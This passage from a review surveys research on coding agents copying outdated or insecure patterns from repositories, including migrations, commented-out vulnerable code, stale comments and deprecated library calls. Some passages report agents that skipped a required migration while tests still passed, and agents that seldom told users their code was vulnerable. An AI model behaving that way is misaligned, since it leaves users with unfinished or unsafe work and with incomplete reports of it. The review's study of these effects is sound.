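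Bhola and colleagues came closest to a realistic setup. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 91 programming tasks with full access to the files, and ran each task three times with SuperCoder's index and three times without it. The model is far stronger than either of the two that Weng and colleagues used. The index raised the share of solved tasks from 41.9% to 50.4%, so developers have a good reason to use one. Its search tool also drops files the agent has deleted and flags outdated results. But every run began with a newly built index, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have done with an old one.

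File access should help, because an agent that opens the current file has both versions in its context, and even the small models mostly avoided the old form in that situation. Unlike those models, the agent would also know which version came from the file. It could then run the tests, which would fail if they reached a call that the current function rejects.

An agent that only needs to call a function doesn't have to edit the file that defines it, and may never open that file if the search result already shows the signature. Tests would also miss an outdated call that still runs. To find out how much this matters, researchers could leave an index one commit behind, give a current agent the live repository, and record whether it opens the defining file before it writes the call.

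## Old code patterns as examples for new code

A coding agent can learn outdated patterns from a repository's live code as well as from an index that lags behind it. For example, a team might decide that its web service should return identifiers as text instead of numbers, but convert only a few files and leave the rest for later. The unconverted files still run and pass their tests, so a coding agent can't tell from them that the team no longer wants code written that way.

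A repository precedent is an implementation choice in existing code that an agent may copy into new code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such precedents influence agents in 5,625 trials. Agents mostly copied the choices in the files closest to their task, even when they would normally choose differently, unless somebody had written down a different rule.

### Six choices with two working answers

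Most of the trials used a small task manager built with Flask, a Python framework for web services. The program handles two resources (kinds of data), tasks and projects. Each resource has three endpoints (addresses that accept requests), one each for creating, updating and listing items, and each endpoint has its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

The researchers chose six details of such code that a programmer can write in two ways. Hidden tests accepted both forms, and a script recorded which one the agent used.

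| Detail | Agents' usual form | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | number, `"id": 1` | string, `"id": "1"` |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Yes/no fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Response | plain object | object wrapped in a `data` field |
| Missing item | return a 404 error directly | raise `NotFound` for a central handler |
| Priority labels | look up in a dictionary | chain of `if` statements |

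The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers deleted all six endpoint files to see what agents write with no example to copy.
2. They restored the files and varied which of them used which form. The prompt told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the detail under study.
3. They set all six files to one form and gave the agent guidance in favour of the other.

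The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. The researchers did not run every agent on every test, but they ran each combination they tested 15 times.

With no example, all four agents preferred the same form of each detail and used it in 359 of 360 runs. When all six files used the opposite form, the agents followed the files, also in 359 of 360 runs. So a team can't predict what an agent will write in an old project from what it writes in an empty one.

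### The nearest files count most

Agents mostly copied files for the resource they were extending. When the three task files used one form and the three project files another, the new task endpoint matched the task files in 347 of 360 runs (96%). When the two forms were swapped, agents copied the project files in 13 of 360 runs (4%).

In 45 of Sonnet's runs, at least one project file used string identifiers while every task file used numbers. The agent followed the task files, even though the project files were in its context each time. It discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of these runs, so it hadn't simply overlooked the project files. The experiment can't show whether the agent followed the task files because they concerned the same resource or because of their location in the repository, since the two never varied separately.

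The results were less predictable when the task files mixed the two forms. This table shows how often agents used the form under test, by the number of task files that contained it. All project files used the opposite form.

| Form under test | One of three files | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| String identifiers | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| `projectId` field names | 12% | 60% | 100% |
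| `is_completed` field names | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Wrapped response | 0% | 7% | 78% |
| Central error handling | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| Dictionary lookup | 45% | 72% | 100% |
| All six | 21% | 49% | 96% |

The file an example appeared in could matter more than the number of examples. In one test with GPT-6 Sol, two of the three task files used string identifiers. The agent used a string in none of 15 runs when these were the create and update files, but in all 15 when they were the update and list files. In a test of field names with Sonnet, the agent followed a single example in the list file in 11 of 15 runs but never followed two examples in the other files. Placement had no clear effect on the identifiers Opus used.

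Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file was so influential. A likely reason is that listing tasks and fetching one task are both read requests, so the list file was the best template for the new code. If so, the old files that most resemble what the team is about to build are the most likely to spread a pattern. The one-file column above probably also overstates a typical file's influence, because its example was in the list file.

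### The same contest in real repositories

The researchers repeated part of the experiment in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing code to use one form or the other, then asked the agent to add an endpoint. This time they gave it no guidance on which form to use and did not tell it to follow conventions.

For error handling, agents matched the files for the same resource in all 945 runs that passed the tests and could be classified. Changing the other resource's files made no difference. For wrapped responses, agents matched the nearby files in 355 of 417 successful runs (85%), but this figure overstates how much those files influenced them. In 207 of the 417 runs, the existing code returned plain objects, which agents also prefer when they have no example. In the other 210, the existing code wrapped its responses, and agents did the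 same 148 times (70%).

Sonnet always copied the wrapper in two of the repositories but never in the Go project, although every relevant file there used it. Existing code strongly influences what a model writes, but a team can't rely on it to maintain a convention that the model wouldn't have chosen itself.

### A written rule redirects the agent

In the third stage, all six endpoints contradicted what the user wanted. The researchers tested identifiers and wrapped responses with two of the agents. A run succeeded if it passed the tests and used the requested form:

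| Guidance in the task | Sonnet 4.6, identifiers | Sonnet 4.6, responses | GPT-6 Sol, identifiers | GPT-6 Sol, responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 60 |
| Code example | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 38 of 60 |
| Written rule | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 59 of 60 |
| Rule and example | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 60 of 60 |

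The code example was a short snippet such as `"id": str(task.id)`, with no explanation. The written rule was an instruction to use strings for task identifiers in the new endpoint, with a note that this "takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers".

The rule both named the form and ranked it above the existing code, and the experiment didn't test these separately. The ranking may not be necessary, since plain rules without one also prevailed over contrary code in the experiments by Xu and Wu and by Mohammadi and colleagues. But adding it takes one sentence and makes clear to the agent that the contradiction is intentional.

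If written rules prevail because models rank user messages above tool output, as Xu and Wu suggest, then a snippet alone should also have prevailed over the old code, because the snippet was in the user's message and the agent read the old code through tools. GPT-6 Sol always followed the snippet, but Sonnet did so in only 8 of 30 runs, although explicit wording worked with both models. Perhaps the ranking describes OpenAI's model better than Anthropic's, or perhaps GPT-6 Sol was more likely to treat a snippet as a requirement.

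The rule worked equally well in the instruction file (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) and in the task itself, with 60 successes out of 60 in each place. In the four open-source repositories, adding a rule to the instruction file raised successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. A developer can therefore write the rule once in that file instead of remembering to include it in every request. These tests covered only one convention, the wrapped response.

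### What this means for a half-finished migration

A migration replaces an old way of doing something with a new one throughout a project. While it is under way, the repository contains both, and agents keep adding code. Whether their additions help depends on how often they choose the new form. If a share s of n files already uses it, and the next file will use it with probability f, the expected share afterwards is

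(n × s + f) / (n + 1).

If agents use the new form at a rate below the share of files already converted, that share is expected to fall as they add files. In the Flask experiment, agents used the new form 49% of the time on average when two of the three task files had it. Adding a fourth file would therefore be expected to lower the converted share from 67% to about 62%, even if nobody reverted any existing code.

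The rates behind this average vary widely. With two of three files converted, the move to string identifiers would progress, since agents used strings 82% of the time. For `is_completed`, agents wrote the old form in 59 of 60 runs, so the migration would make almost no progress until somebody converted the last file. These rates come from one small program and a prompt that asked agents to follow conventions, so they are better evidence of the problem's direction than of its size.

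The results favour converting one resource completely before starting the next. Suppose a team has time to convert three of the six files, and both resources will get new endpoints equally often:

- If it converts all three task files, about 96% of new task endpoints and 4% of new project endpoints will use the new form, or 50% overall.
- If it converts one task file and two project files, the shares will be about 21% and 49%, or 35% overall.

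This assumes that the resources behave alike and have little effect on each other. Concentrating the work also makes the result more predictable, because everyone knows which part of the project agents can safely copy.

Human developers behave similarly. Google engineers write in the deprecation chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* that existing uses of a widely used old system exert a "pull", attracting a large share of new uses even when people are told to avoid the system. In their experience, a notice that a system is obsolete slightly reduces new uses but rarely gets anyone to convert existing ones. They recommend giving the migration an owner and showing most warnings only on newly changed lines, where the programmer can act on them.

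*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the same problem in an OpenAI product written entirely by Codex. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote down its preferred patterns for new code and steadily removed the old examples by having background agents look for deviations and propose small corrections. This is one team's account, and it does not include a comparison.

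For a migration, the evidence supports adding a short rule to the instruction file with the new form, where it applies, and a statement that the rule takes precedence over existing code. That statement is the opposite of the sentence Xu and Wu tested on stale files. If the team abandons the migration, somebody has to revisit the rule, or it will become stale too.

An automatic check is a useful backstop where a program can recognise the old form. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that ContextCov, a tool that turns AGENTS.md rules into checks outside the model, achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt alone. The project's ordinary tests can't catch the old form, because they normally pass with either one.

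*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests can completely miss an unfinished migration. It gave agents 20 large migrations, such as rewriting a C library in Rust, and audited whether the old technology was gone. In 30 of 520 runs, the agent preserved the program's behaviour by skipping the migration. Only 28 runs passed every check, so teams cannot yet depend on an agent to do a whole migration, though changing an identifier format is far easier than changing a programming language. Counting the remaining uses of the old pattern would be a better way for a team to measure its progress than checking that the tests pass.

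Teams with no written conventions could have a tool draft them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that infers rules from documents and code, looks for counterexamples and consults the project's history when needed. With its guidance, three models followed 7% to 11% more of the applicable rules, in relative terms. In a sample of its rules, 86% were correct. During a migration, a person should review the draft, because the code alone may not show which of two existing forms the team wants.

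### Why agents copied less in another experiment

These results seem to conflict with those of Mohammadi and colleagues. When they removed the written standard, agents used the form shown in existing code in only 33% of decisions. If agents reliably copy nearby code, that figure should have been much higher.

An obvious difference is that the prompt in the second stage of the Flask experiment told agents to follow existing conventions, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues provided code that agents could read but did not tell them to copy it. Yet the prompts in the open-source repositories did not include that instruction either, and agents still copied the error handling every time. The instruction may have strengthened the effect, but it can't be the whole explanation.

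How closely the existing code matched the task probably matters more. In one experiment, an agent adding a task endpoint had three other task endpoints to imitate. In the other, each new piece of code needed different calculations, and the examples were spread across existing modules. Those modules may have been more like the project files, which agents mostly ignored when the task files showed something else.

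The length of the work could also contribute. The Flask agents wrote one endpoint in a fresh session, but Mohammadi and colleagues gave theirs twelve tasks in a row. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on chains of five tasks in real Python libraries. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant original functions during the first task and 35.4% during the fifth.

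In a study by Ma and colleagues, agents read nearly all of the relevant functions they had written in earlier tasks, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. The study measured whether new code called existing functions, which is different from copying a convention, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a long series, an agent may also start copying its own code. If it writes the first piece in its own style, that piece becomes the closest example for the next eleven. An early departure from the project's conventions could account for many of the decisions in the 33%. Results broken down by task would show whether this happened.

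Finally, the 33% is an average over ten conventions, from money to function names. The Flask results suggest that such an average can hide large differences, since agents followed two converted files 82% of the time for identifiers but only 2% for yes/no fields. Existing code therefore varies in how strongly it guides agents. To learn which difference matters most, researchers could rerun the trials without a standard on a single task, with the examples placed in the same kind of code as the task.

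### When the old pattern is insecure

Zhu and colleagues chose details for which both the old and new forms worked, so copying the old form did no damage. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied harmful copying in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They asked whether a security flaw in existing code makes an agent more likely to write a similar flaw elsewhere.

Insecure code may have been wrong from the start rather than outdated. But when a team fixes a flaw in one function and leaves it in similar ones, the result is a dangerous half-finished migration, because the remaining copies look like normal project code.

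The study had two parts, and in both the task stayed the same while the security of other code varied:

- In 96 tasks, an agent wrote a new web application in a repository that contained no other applications, secure ones or insecure ones. The new application did not depend on any of them.
- In 20 pairs of tasks from five established C and C++ projects, an agent filled in a missing piece of code. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

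The researchers ran known attacks against the results. They tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with three models on the web applications and five on the C and C++ projects.

Other web applications in the repository had a modest effect. Compared with having none, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points and secure ones raised it by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure similar code averaged 35.4 points and ranged from 25 to 49. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote secure code in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was not.

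Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the task depends on surrounding code. An agent had to study the C and C++ projects to fill in the missing code, but could write a web application without reading the code around it. The Flask experiment showed a similar contrast between task and project files. However, the larger figure comes from only 20 pairs, which the researchers selected because similar code existed, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

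When the researchers asked agents from three of the models whether the vulnerable code they had written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead to explain their choices, they cited similar insecure code in 76.5% of cases. These after-the-fact explanations may not describe the real cause, but they are consistent with the controlled comparison. Without being asked, agents rarely warned the user about the flaw, mentioning it in 0% to 12% of final replies about vulnerable code, depending on the model.

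Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style, as many instruction files do, widened the gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code for all five models in the C and C++ projects. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap, and so did a general reminder about security. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run when the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% of runs when it was not.

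In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure examples. It seems to have made agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good patterns from bad ones. A blanket instruction to distrust old code would cause a similar problem in a migration, where the team wants agents to copy some of that code.

A separate review after the agent finishes looks promising, because the agents found many flaws when asked. But the researchers asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often a review would wrongly flag sound code. They also recommend fixing existing flaws before delegating related work. This removes the bad example, and in their experiments, nearby secure code made new code more secure.

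## Commented-out code and comments that no longer match

Code can pass on a flaw even after someone has disabled it. Programmers often comment out a few lines instead of deleting them, to turn a feature off for a while, try an alternative or keep the old version at hand. In Python, they put a `#` at the start of each line, and the program then runs as if the lines were gone.

Commented-out code is code that the project doesn't currently use. The comment marker shows that the code is disabled, but not when or why someone disabled it, or whether they plan to restore it. Python skips these lines, but an agent that opens the file reads them alongside the code it is about to edit. They have the same syntax as that code and often the same variable names.

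In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found commented-out code in 84.62% of 6,403 popular Python repositories and in 13.09% of their files. It made up roughly one in 21 comment lines. To see how much of it was defective, they removed the comment markers and ran CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known kinds of flaws in code. CodeQL flagged 21.19% of the lines it scanned.

That last figure is rough. The scan covered only 5% of the disabled lines, after the researchers left out files that stopped being valid Python. The published counts also include more affected repositories (3,055) than affected files (3,023), which can't be right.

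### An old call above the gap

Huang and colleagues tested whether commented-out code affects what a model writes. They took 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL had found a flaw. About a fifth of the flaws were security vulnerabilities, and most of the rest were ordinary defects or maintenance problems. They removed the flawed lines and put them back as a comment at one of 11 positions, from eight lines above the resulting gap to three lines below it. GitHub Copilot and Cursor then filled the gap, each with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CodeQL checked whether the original flaw had returned.

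One of the files is a small program that connects to a server over an encrypted connection:

1. The program opens a plain connection, `s`. Further down it sends data through `ssl_s`, the encrypted version. The lines that create `ssl_s` are missing, so the tool has to write them.
2. With no disabled code in the file, Copilot wrote lines that specify a secure version of the encryption protocol.
3. The researchers then inserted the original lines above the gap as a comment, beginning `# ssl_s = ssl.wrap_socket(s,`. These lines require a certificate from the server but specify no protocol version.
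4. Copilot now wrote a live call to `ssl.wrap_socket`, again with no version, so the connection could fall back on an old and insecure protocol.

The call is also outdated. Python's maintainers removed `ssl.wrap_socket` in version 3.12, so on a recent installation the new code would fail as soon as it ran.

### What the 58.17% measures

According to the paper's abstract, defective commented-out code makes the tools generate more defective code, "reaching up to 58.17 percent". That is easy to misread as a defect rate. It is a relative increase, and the largest of 44 comparisons. With no disabled code, Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the flaw in 416 of 1,000 files. With the flawed code three lines below the gap, it did so in 658:

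(658 − 416) / 416 = 58.17%.

The defect rate therefore rose from 41.6% to 65.8%, or by 24.2 percentage points. Averaged over the 11 positions, the relative increase was between 21% and 25% for each combination of tool and model. The position mattered a great deal in Copilot and much less in Cursor:

| Tool and model | No disabled code | Flawed code above the gap | Flawed code below the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
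| Copilot, GPT-4o | 39.4% | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 44.8% | 64.6% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.9% | 70.8% | 74.0% |

Copilot completes code using the text on both sides of the cursor, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it gives extra weight to the text after the cursor. In real repositories, however, they found that disabled code near a similar live snippet is above it about nine times out of ten. Weighting the positions by that frequency lowers Copilot's average increase to about 13% with Claude and 16% with GPT-4o. Each rate in the first column has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so Copilot's small increases for code above the cursor are rather uncertain.

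A second control used random commented-out code of the same length but without defects, and it always led to fewer flaws than the defective code did. In Copilot, random code above the gap led to about as many flaws as no commented-out code, so the presence of a comment alone can't explain the increase seen with defective code. In the other cases, the number of flaws often differed from that baseline, which suggests that irrelevant commented-out code can also change what a tool writes.

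Random code is a weak control in one respect, because it is unrelated to the missing lines. The defective code fits the gap exactly because the researchers cut it from there, so a tool with no other information about what belonged in the gap could reasonably infer that the lines should be restored. Commented-out code that did the same job correctly would have been a better comparison.

In a real file, the code that replaced the disabled lines is often only a few lines away. The small models that Weng and colleagues tested mostly avoided an old function signature when the prompt also contained the current one. Disabled code may likewise do less harm when its replacement is visible.

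### Half the code, a warning tag and an instruction

Huang and colleagues next deleted the second half of each commented-out snippet. The tools still reproduced the flaws more often than they did with no commented-out code. The average increase fell to 10% and 14% in Copilot, but in Cursor with GPT-4o it rose from 25% to 32%. The researchers conclude that the tools reason from a fragment to the complete defect.

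At least some cases have a simpler explanation. In the encryption example, the flaw is a missing protocol version, and the first half of the snippet already contains the call to `ssl.wrap_socket`, so cutting off the end can't remove the flaw.

Warning labels did little to protect the model. When the researchers put the tag `<Vulnerable>` before and after each snippet, the average increase was still between 15% and 32%. They count this as a success for their editor plugin, which adds the tags to alert developers, because the tags didn't disturb the model.

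Finally, they added the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code." to the prompts with the snippet one line below the gap. Flaws fell by 21.84% at most, which the researchers consider too little. But that percentage includes all the flaws the tools would have written anyway. A tool that ignored the disabled code perfectly would still have made those. The last column below compares the reduction only with the flaws that the disabled code had added:

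| Tool and model | No disabled code | Disabled code | With instruction | Total reduction | Share of added flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 | 16.9% | 55% |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 | 10.0% | 29% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 | 21.8% | all |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 | 4.9% | 23% |

By this measure, the instruction removed all of the damage in one case and between a quarter and a half of it in the others. That is better than the headline suggests, but still much weaker than the effect of the sentence Xu and Wu used to get current agents to disregard a stale convention. The models may account for much of the difference, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024.

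### Comments that outlive the code they describe

A comment in ordinary language can become wrong without anyone touching it or the file it is in. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) looked for such comments in the Linux kernel. In January 2010, a developer wrote a comment that mentions the function `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`. Another change removed the function that April, but the comment was still there in version 6.18-rc1, more than 15 years later, along with the line of code it explained, a check that could no longer have any effect.

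The researchers' tool checked 83,241 mentions of functions in the kernel's comments and flagged 869 (1.0%) as stale. About 60% of the mentions it could trace to a function were in a different file from that function, so the person changing the function would not have seen the comment.

The true rate is probably higher than 1.0%. In a hand check, 178 of 200 flagged mentions were stale, but so were 2 of 200 unflagged ones. Applying those shares to all the mentions gives about 1,600 stale references, or 1.9%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two stale unflagged mentions, but it is roughly similar to the 1.27% that Treude and Baltes found for names in instruction files.

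Like Treude and Baltes's check, the tool misses comments that describe the wrong behaviour without naming a missing function.

### Wrong descriptions and wrong code

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi, 2026) tested whether comments help a model repair faulty Java methods. GPT-3.5 wrote five one-sentence comments for each method, covering what it does, why, how, when to use it and what it guarantees. The comments described the repaired version, but the model under test saw them above the faulty one. CodeT5+, a small model trained with such comments, reproduced the developer's exact fix for 9.80% of methods when the test methods had comments and 2.78% when they had none.

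When the researchers generated the comments from the faulty version instead, the benefit disappeared. CodeT5+ scored 2.67%, slightly below its result without comments, and the other models matched or fell slightly below theirs.

In this study, comments were useful when they contradicted the code by describing what it should have done, but not when they matched the code, including its bug. So when a comment and a function disagree, an agent can't assume that the comment is outdated.

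Vitale and colleagues also describe an accurate comment that misled the model. A method saved a user's answer and then reported the result as an event. The comment mentioned catching exceptions "to set in the event", and the model wrongly put the answer into the event. When the researchers deleted that phrase, the model produced the correct fix. With one example, it's hard to know whether the phrase caused the error or whether any small edit would have changed the result.

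Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, measured what a single error in a comment costs. They gave four small models programming problems together with a plan for the solution, written as comments by a stronger model. Then they changed one step of each plan, or the name of the algorithm, and left the rest alone. The average share of problems solved was:

- 48.8% with no plan
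- 66.7% with a correct plan
- 48.2% with one step wrong.

An outdated comment is often like the third kind, mostly right but with one detail that has changed. Here, one such detail cancelled the whole benefit, but only one of the four models did significantly worse than with no plan. Comments written for a different problem did much more harm, lowering the success rate by an average of 20.8 points. However, the models were writing new programs, so they had no existing code to check the comments against.

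When a model is given both code and a description that contradicts it, it often follows the description. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions and changed either the code or the comment or name describing it, so that the two disagreed. For example, a function described as testing for even numbers might test for odd ones. Four open models then predicted what each function returns. Their accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched the description.

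The models made the same mistake when they wrote tests. When the code had changed but the description had not, which is how most comments go stale, the share of correct checks in those tests fell by 30 to 44 percentage points. A test based on an old comment fails on working code, and an agent that trusted the test might then change the code back to its old behaviour. These effects are probably inflated, since the researchers kept only examples that had confused at least one of the models.

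Larger models are misled less by false comments, but they are still affected. In *CodeCrash* (2025), Lam, Huang and colleagues inserted deliberately false comments into short programs and asked 17 models to predict the output without reasoning step by step. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 6 to 7 points when the false comments were generic, but 32 points on one set of problems when they gave a plausible wrong hint about the result. An outdated comment is likely to be plausible, because it used to be true. Models trained to reason at length held up better under most of the changes tested, but used two to three times as many reasoning tokens.

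An incorrect comment can also be worse than no comment. According to *Inside Out* (2025), Macke and Doyle (2024) found that incorrect comments could substantially reduce the quality of the tests a model wrote, while missing or incomplete comments had little effect.

### How much of this applies to coding agents

None of these experiments tested coding agents as people now use them. Huang and colleagues tested completion tools that filled one gap in one open file, and the other studies gave a model a single prompt. An agent can run a function instead of guessing what it returns, and can check the project's history to see when somebody disabled a block of code, but it may not do either unless asked.

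Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) provide some indirect evidence from a more recent system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. They made a tidy and an untidy version of six repositories and ran 33 tasks ten times on each version. In three of the repositories, the tidying included deleting commented-out code. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on tidy code and 92.1% on untidy code, a negligible difference. On tidy code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

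Disabled code was one of many things that differed between the versions, so its share of the saving is unknown. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four of the pairs and concluded that comments did not drive the difference, but the comments they removed were redundant rather than wrong. Both authors work for SonarSource, whose analyser they used to define tidiness. The unchanged pass rate is mildly reassuring about clutter in general, but the tests checked only the requested features, so they would not show whether an agent had copied a flaw from a disabled block.

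A team doesn't need to wait for better evidence before deleting commented-out code. Deleting it loses almost nothing, because version control keeps the old lines. A comment that no longer matches the code takes more work to fix, since somebody first has to find out which one is wrong.

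## Deprecated library functions

A change to a library can make a repository's code outdated even if nobody edits the repository. PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, once solved least-squares problems with `torch.gels()`. Its maintainers deprecated that function in favour of `torch.lstsq()` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq()` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()` in June 2021. Deprecating a function means advising against its use, usually because a later release will remove it. Until that release, the old calls keep working and the project's tests keep passing.

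A coding agent can pick up a deprecated call from the repository or from its model's training data. The repository may still contain the call because developers are slow to change code that works. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang et al., 2024) cites a finding by McDonnell and colleagues that developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls. The model may also reproduce the call from its training data, which mixes code written for many versions of the library. If both sources contain the same deprecated call, the agent has little evidence that it is outdated.

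Whether a call to a deprecated function is wrong depends on the library version the project uses. A project that stays on PyTorch 1.8 can call `torch.lstsq()` without problems, and an agent that updates the call might break the code.

### How the surrounding code affects the call

Wang and colleagues measured how often models write deprecated calls, using models that few people would now choose for coding. They built their test in four steps:

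1. They read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries and listed 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement.
2. They searched public repositories for code that used either one. This produced 9,022 outdated functions, which contained the old call, and 19,103 up-to-date functions, which contained the new one.
3. They cut each function off just before the line with the call and had seven models write the next line.
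4. A script recorded whether that line called the old function, its replacement or neither.

The main measure leaves out the lines that called neither:

deprecated usage rate = lines with the old call ÷ lines with the old or the new call.

| Model | In outdated functions | In up-to-date functions | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen-2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
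| CodeGen-6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Later papers usually quote the last column, but its figures depend on the mix of prompts, and about two thirds of the prompts came from up-to-date functions. The first column is the better guide for a project full of old calls.

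The models had evidently learned both the old and new names. For the six open models, the researchers compared the probability of each name at the point where the call belonged. The old name was more probable when the surrounding function was outdated, and the new name was more probable when it was up to date.

Whether the surrounding code caused the difference is less clear. The two columns come from different functions, not old and new versions of the same function. All of these functions were public, so the models may have seen them in training, and a model that had memorized a function would tend to complete it as its author had. The models also called one of the two listed functions in only 9% to 23% of cases, so the rates describe a small part of their output.

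The rates were mostly below 20% for NumPy but between 50% and 70% for PyTorch, where many of the functions had simply moved to another package. The code around a call looks much the same after such a move, so it gives the model little indication of which name to use.

The researchers also tested two repairs. Both need a program that has the list of old and new names and checks what the model writes:

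- ReplaceAPI deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and lets the model continue with the arguments. With the six open models, 85% to nearly 100% of the repaired lines called the replacement.
- InsertPrompt adds a code comment that names the old function and its replacement, then has the model write the line again. Between 26% and 97% of the new lines called the replacement, with GPT-3.5 at the top.

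ReplaceAPI's high rate is unsurprising, because the program writes the new name itself. But only 31% to 48% of the lines repaired this way matched what the original developer wrote. For GPT-3.5 with InsertPrompt, the figure was 20.5%. Some of the lines that didn't match may still have worked, but changing the name isn't always enough, because a new function often takes different arguments or returns something different.

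### Telling a model that a function is gone

Nobody had told these models which functions were deprecated until they made a mistake. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested what happens when the prompt says so from the start. They define a knowledge conflict by comparing two answers from the same model M:

1. The model gets a question q with no context. Its answer, y = M(q), counts as its parametric knowledge on that question, whether or not it is right.
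2. The researchers write a context c′ that contradicts y.
3. The model gets both and answers again: y′ = M(c′, q).
4. A script classifies y′ as parametric if it matches the remembered answer, conflicting if it follows the new context, and other if it does neither or mixes the two.

For code, the questions were short Python problems. If the model's first answer used a certain function, the new context stated that this function no longer existed. Some versions of the notice also named a replacement with identical behaviour. These are the results for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model:

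| Notice | Model size | Kept the old function | Followed the notice | Used both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 1B | 94.9% | 5.1% | – |
| Function removed | 3B | 84.4% | 15.6% | – |
| Function removed | 8B | 82.6% | 17.4% | – |
| Removed, replacement named | 1B | 83.3% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Removed, replacement named | 3B | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| Removed, replacement named | 8B | 52.2% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

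The models mostly ignored the notice, though the larger ones followed it more often in the code tests. Bae and colleagues write in their summary that larger models rely more on memory, but this describes the results from their general-knowledge questions.

They also suggest that naming a replacement may do harm, because the answers that used it were less often correct. That is true of the two smaller models. Naming a replacement did no net harm for the 8B model, since 14.1% of all its answers both followed the notice and were correct with or without a named replacement.

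The low compliance is only limited evidence of model error because the notices were invented. Python had not removed these functions, and rejecting a false claim about Python is not a mistake. Some prompts avoided this problem by asking the model to imagine a Python-like language without the function.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the conflict from the models' internal activations. A probe trained on general-knowledge questions recognised conflicts in the code tests with up to 80.65% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. That was the best result among the 8B model's 32 layers, most of which scored about 50%. The data for the code tests contained equal numbers of true and conflicting statements, so the probe may have learned to recognise a contradictory prompt rather than to predict which side the model would take.

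Finally, the researchers tried to steer the models by shifting their activations along the direction the probe had found. With the general-knowledge probe, this changed the 8B model's choice in 12.6% of the code tests. Steering towards memory worked more often (25.0%) than steering towards the notice (9.2%). Only steering towards the notice would help a developer with an outdated model, so for now the method is a research tool rather than a practical fix.

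### Real updates, with a short notice or full documentation

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 270 real updates to eight Python libraries instead of the invented notices. Of these updates, 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 modified one and 97 added one. The libraries released all the updates after December 2023, and the eleven models were trained on earlier data.

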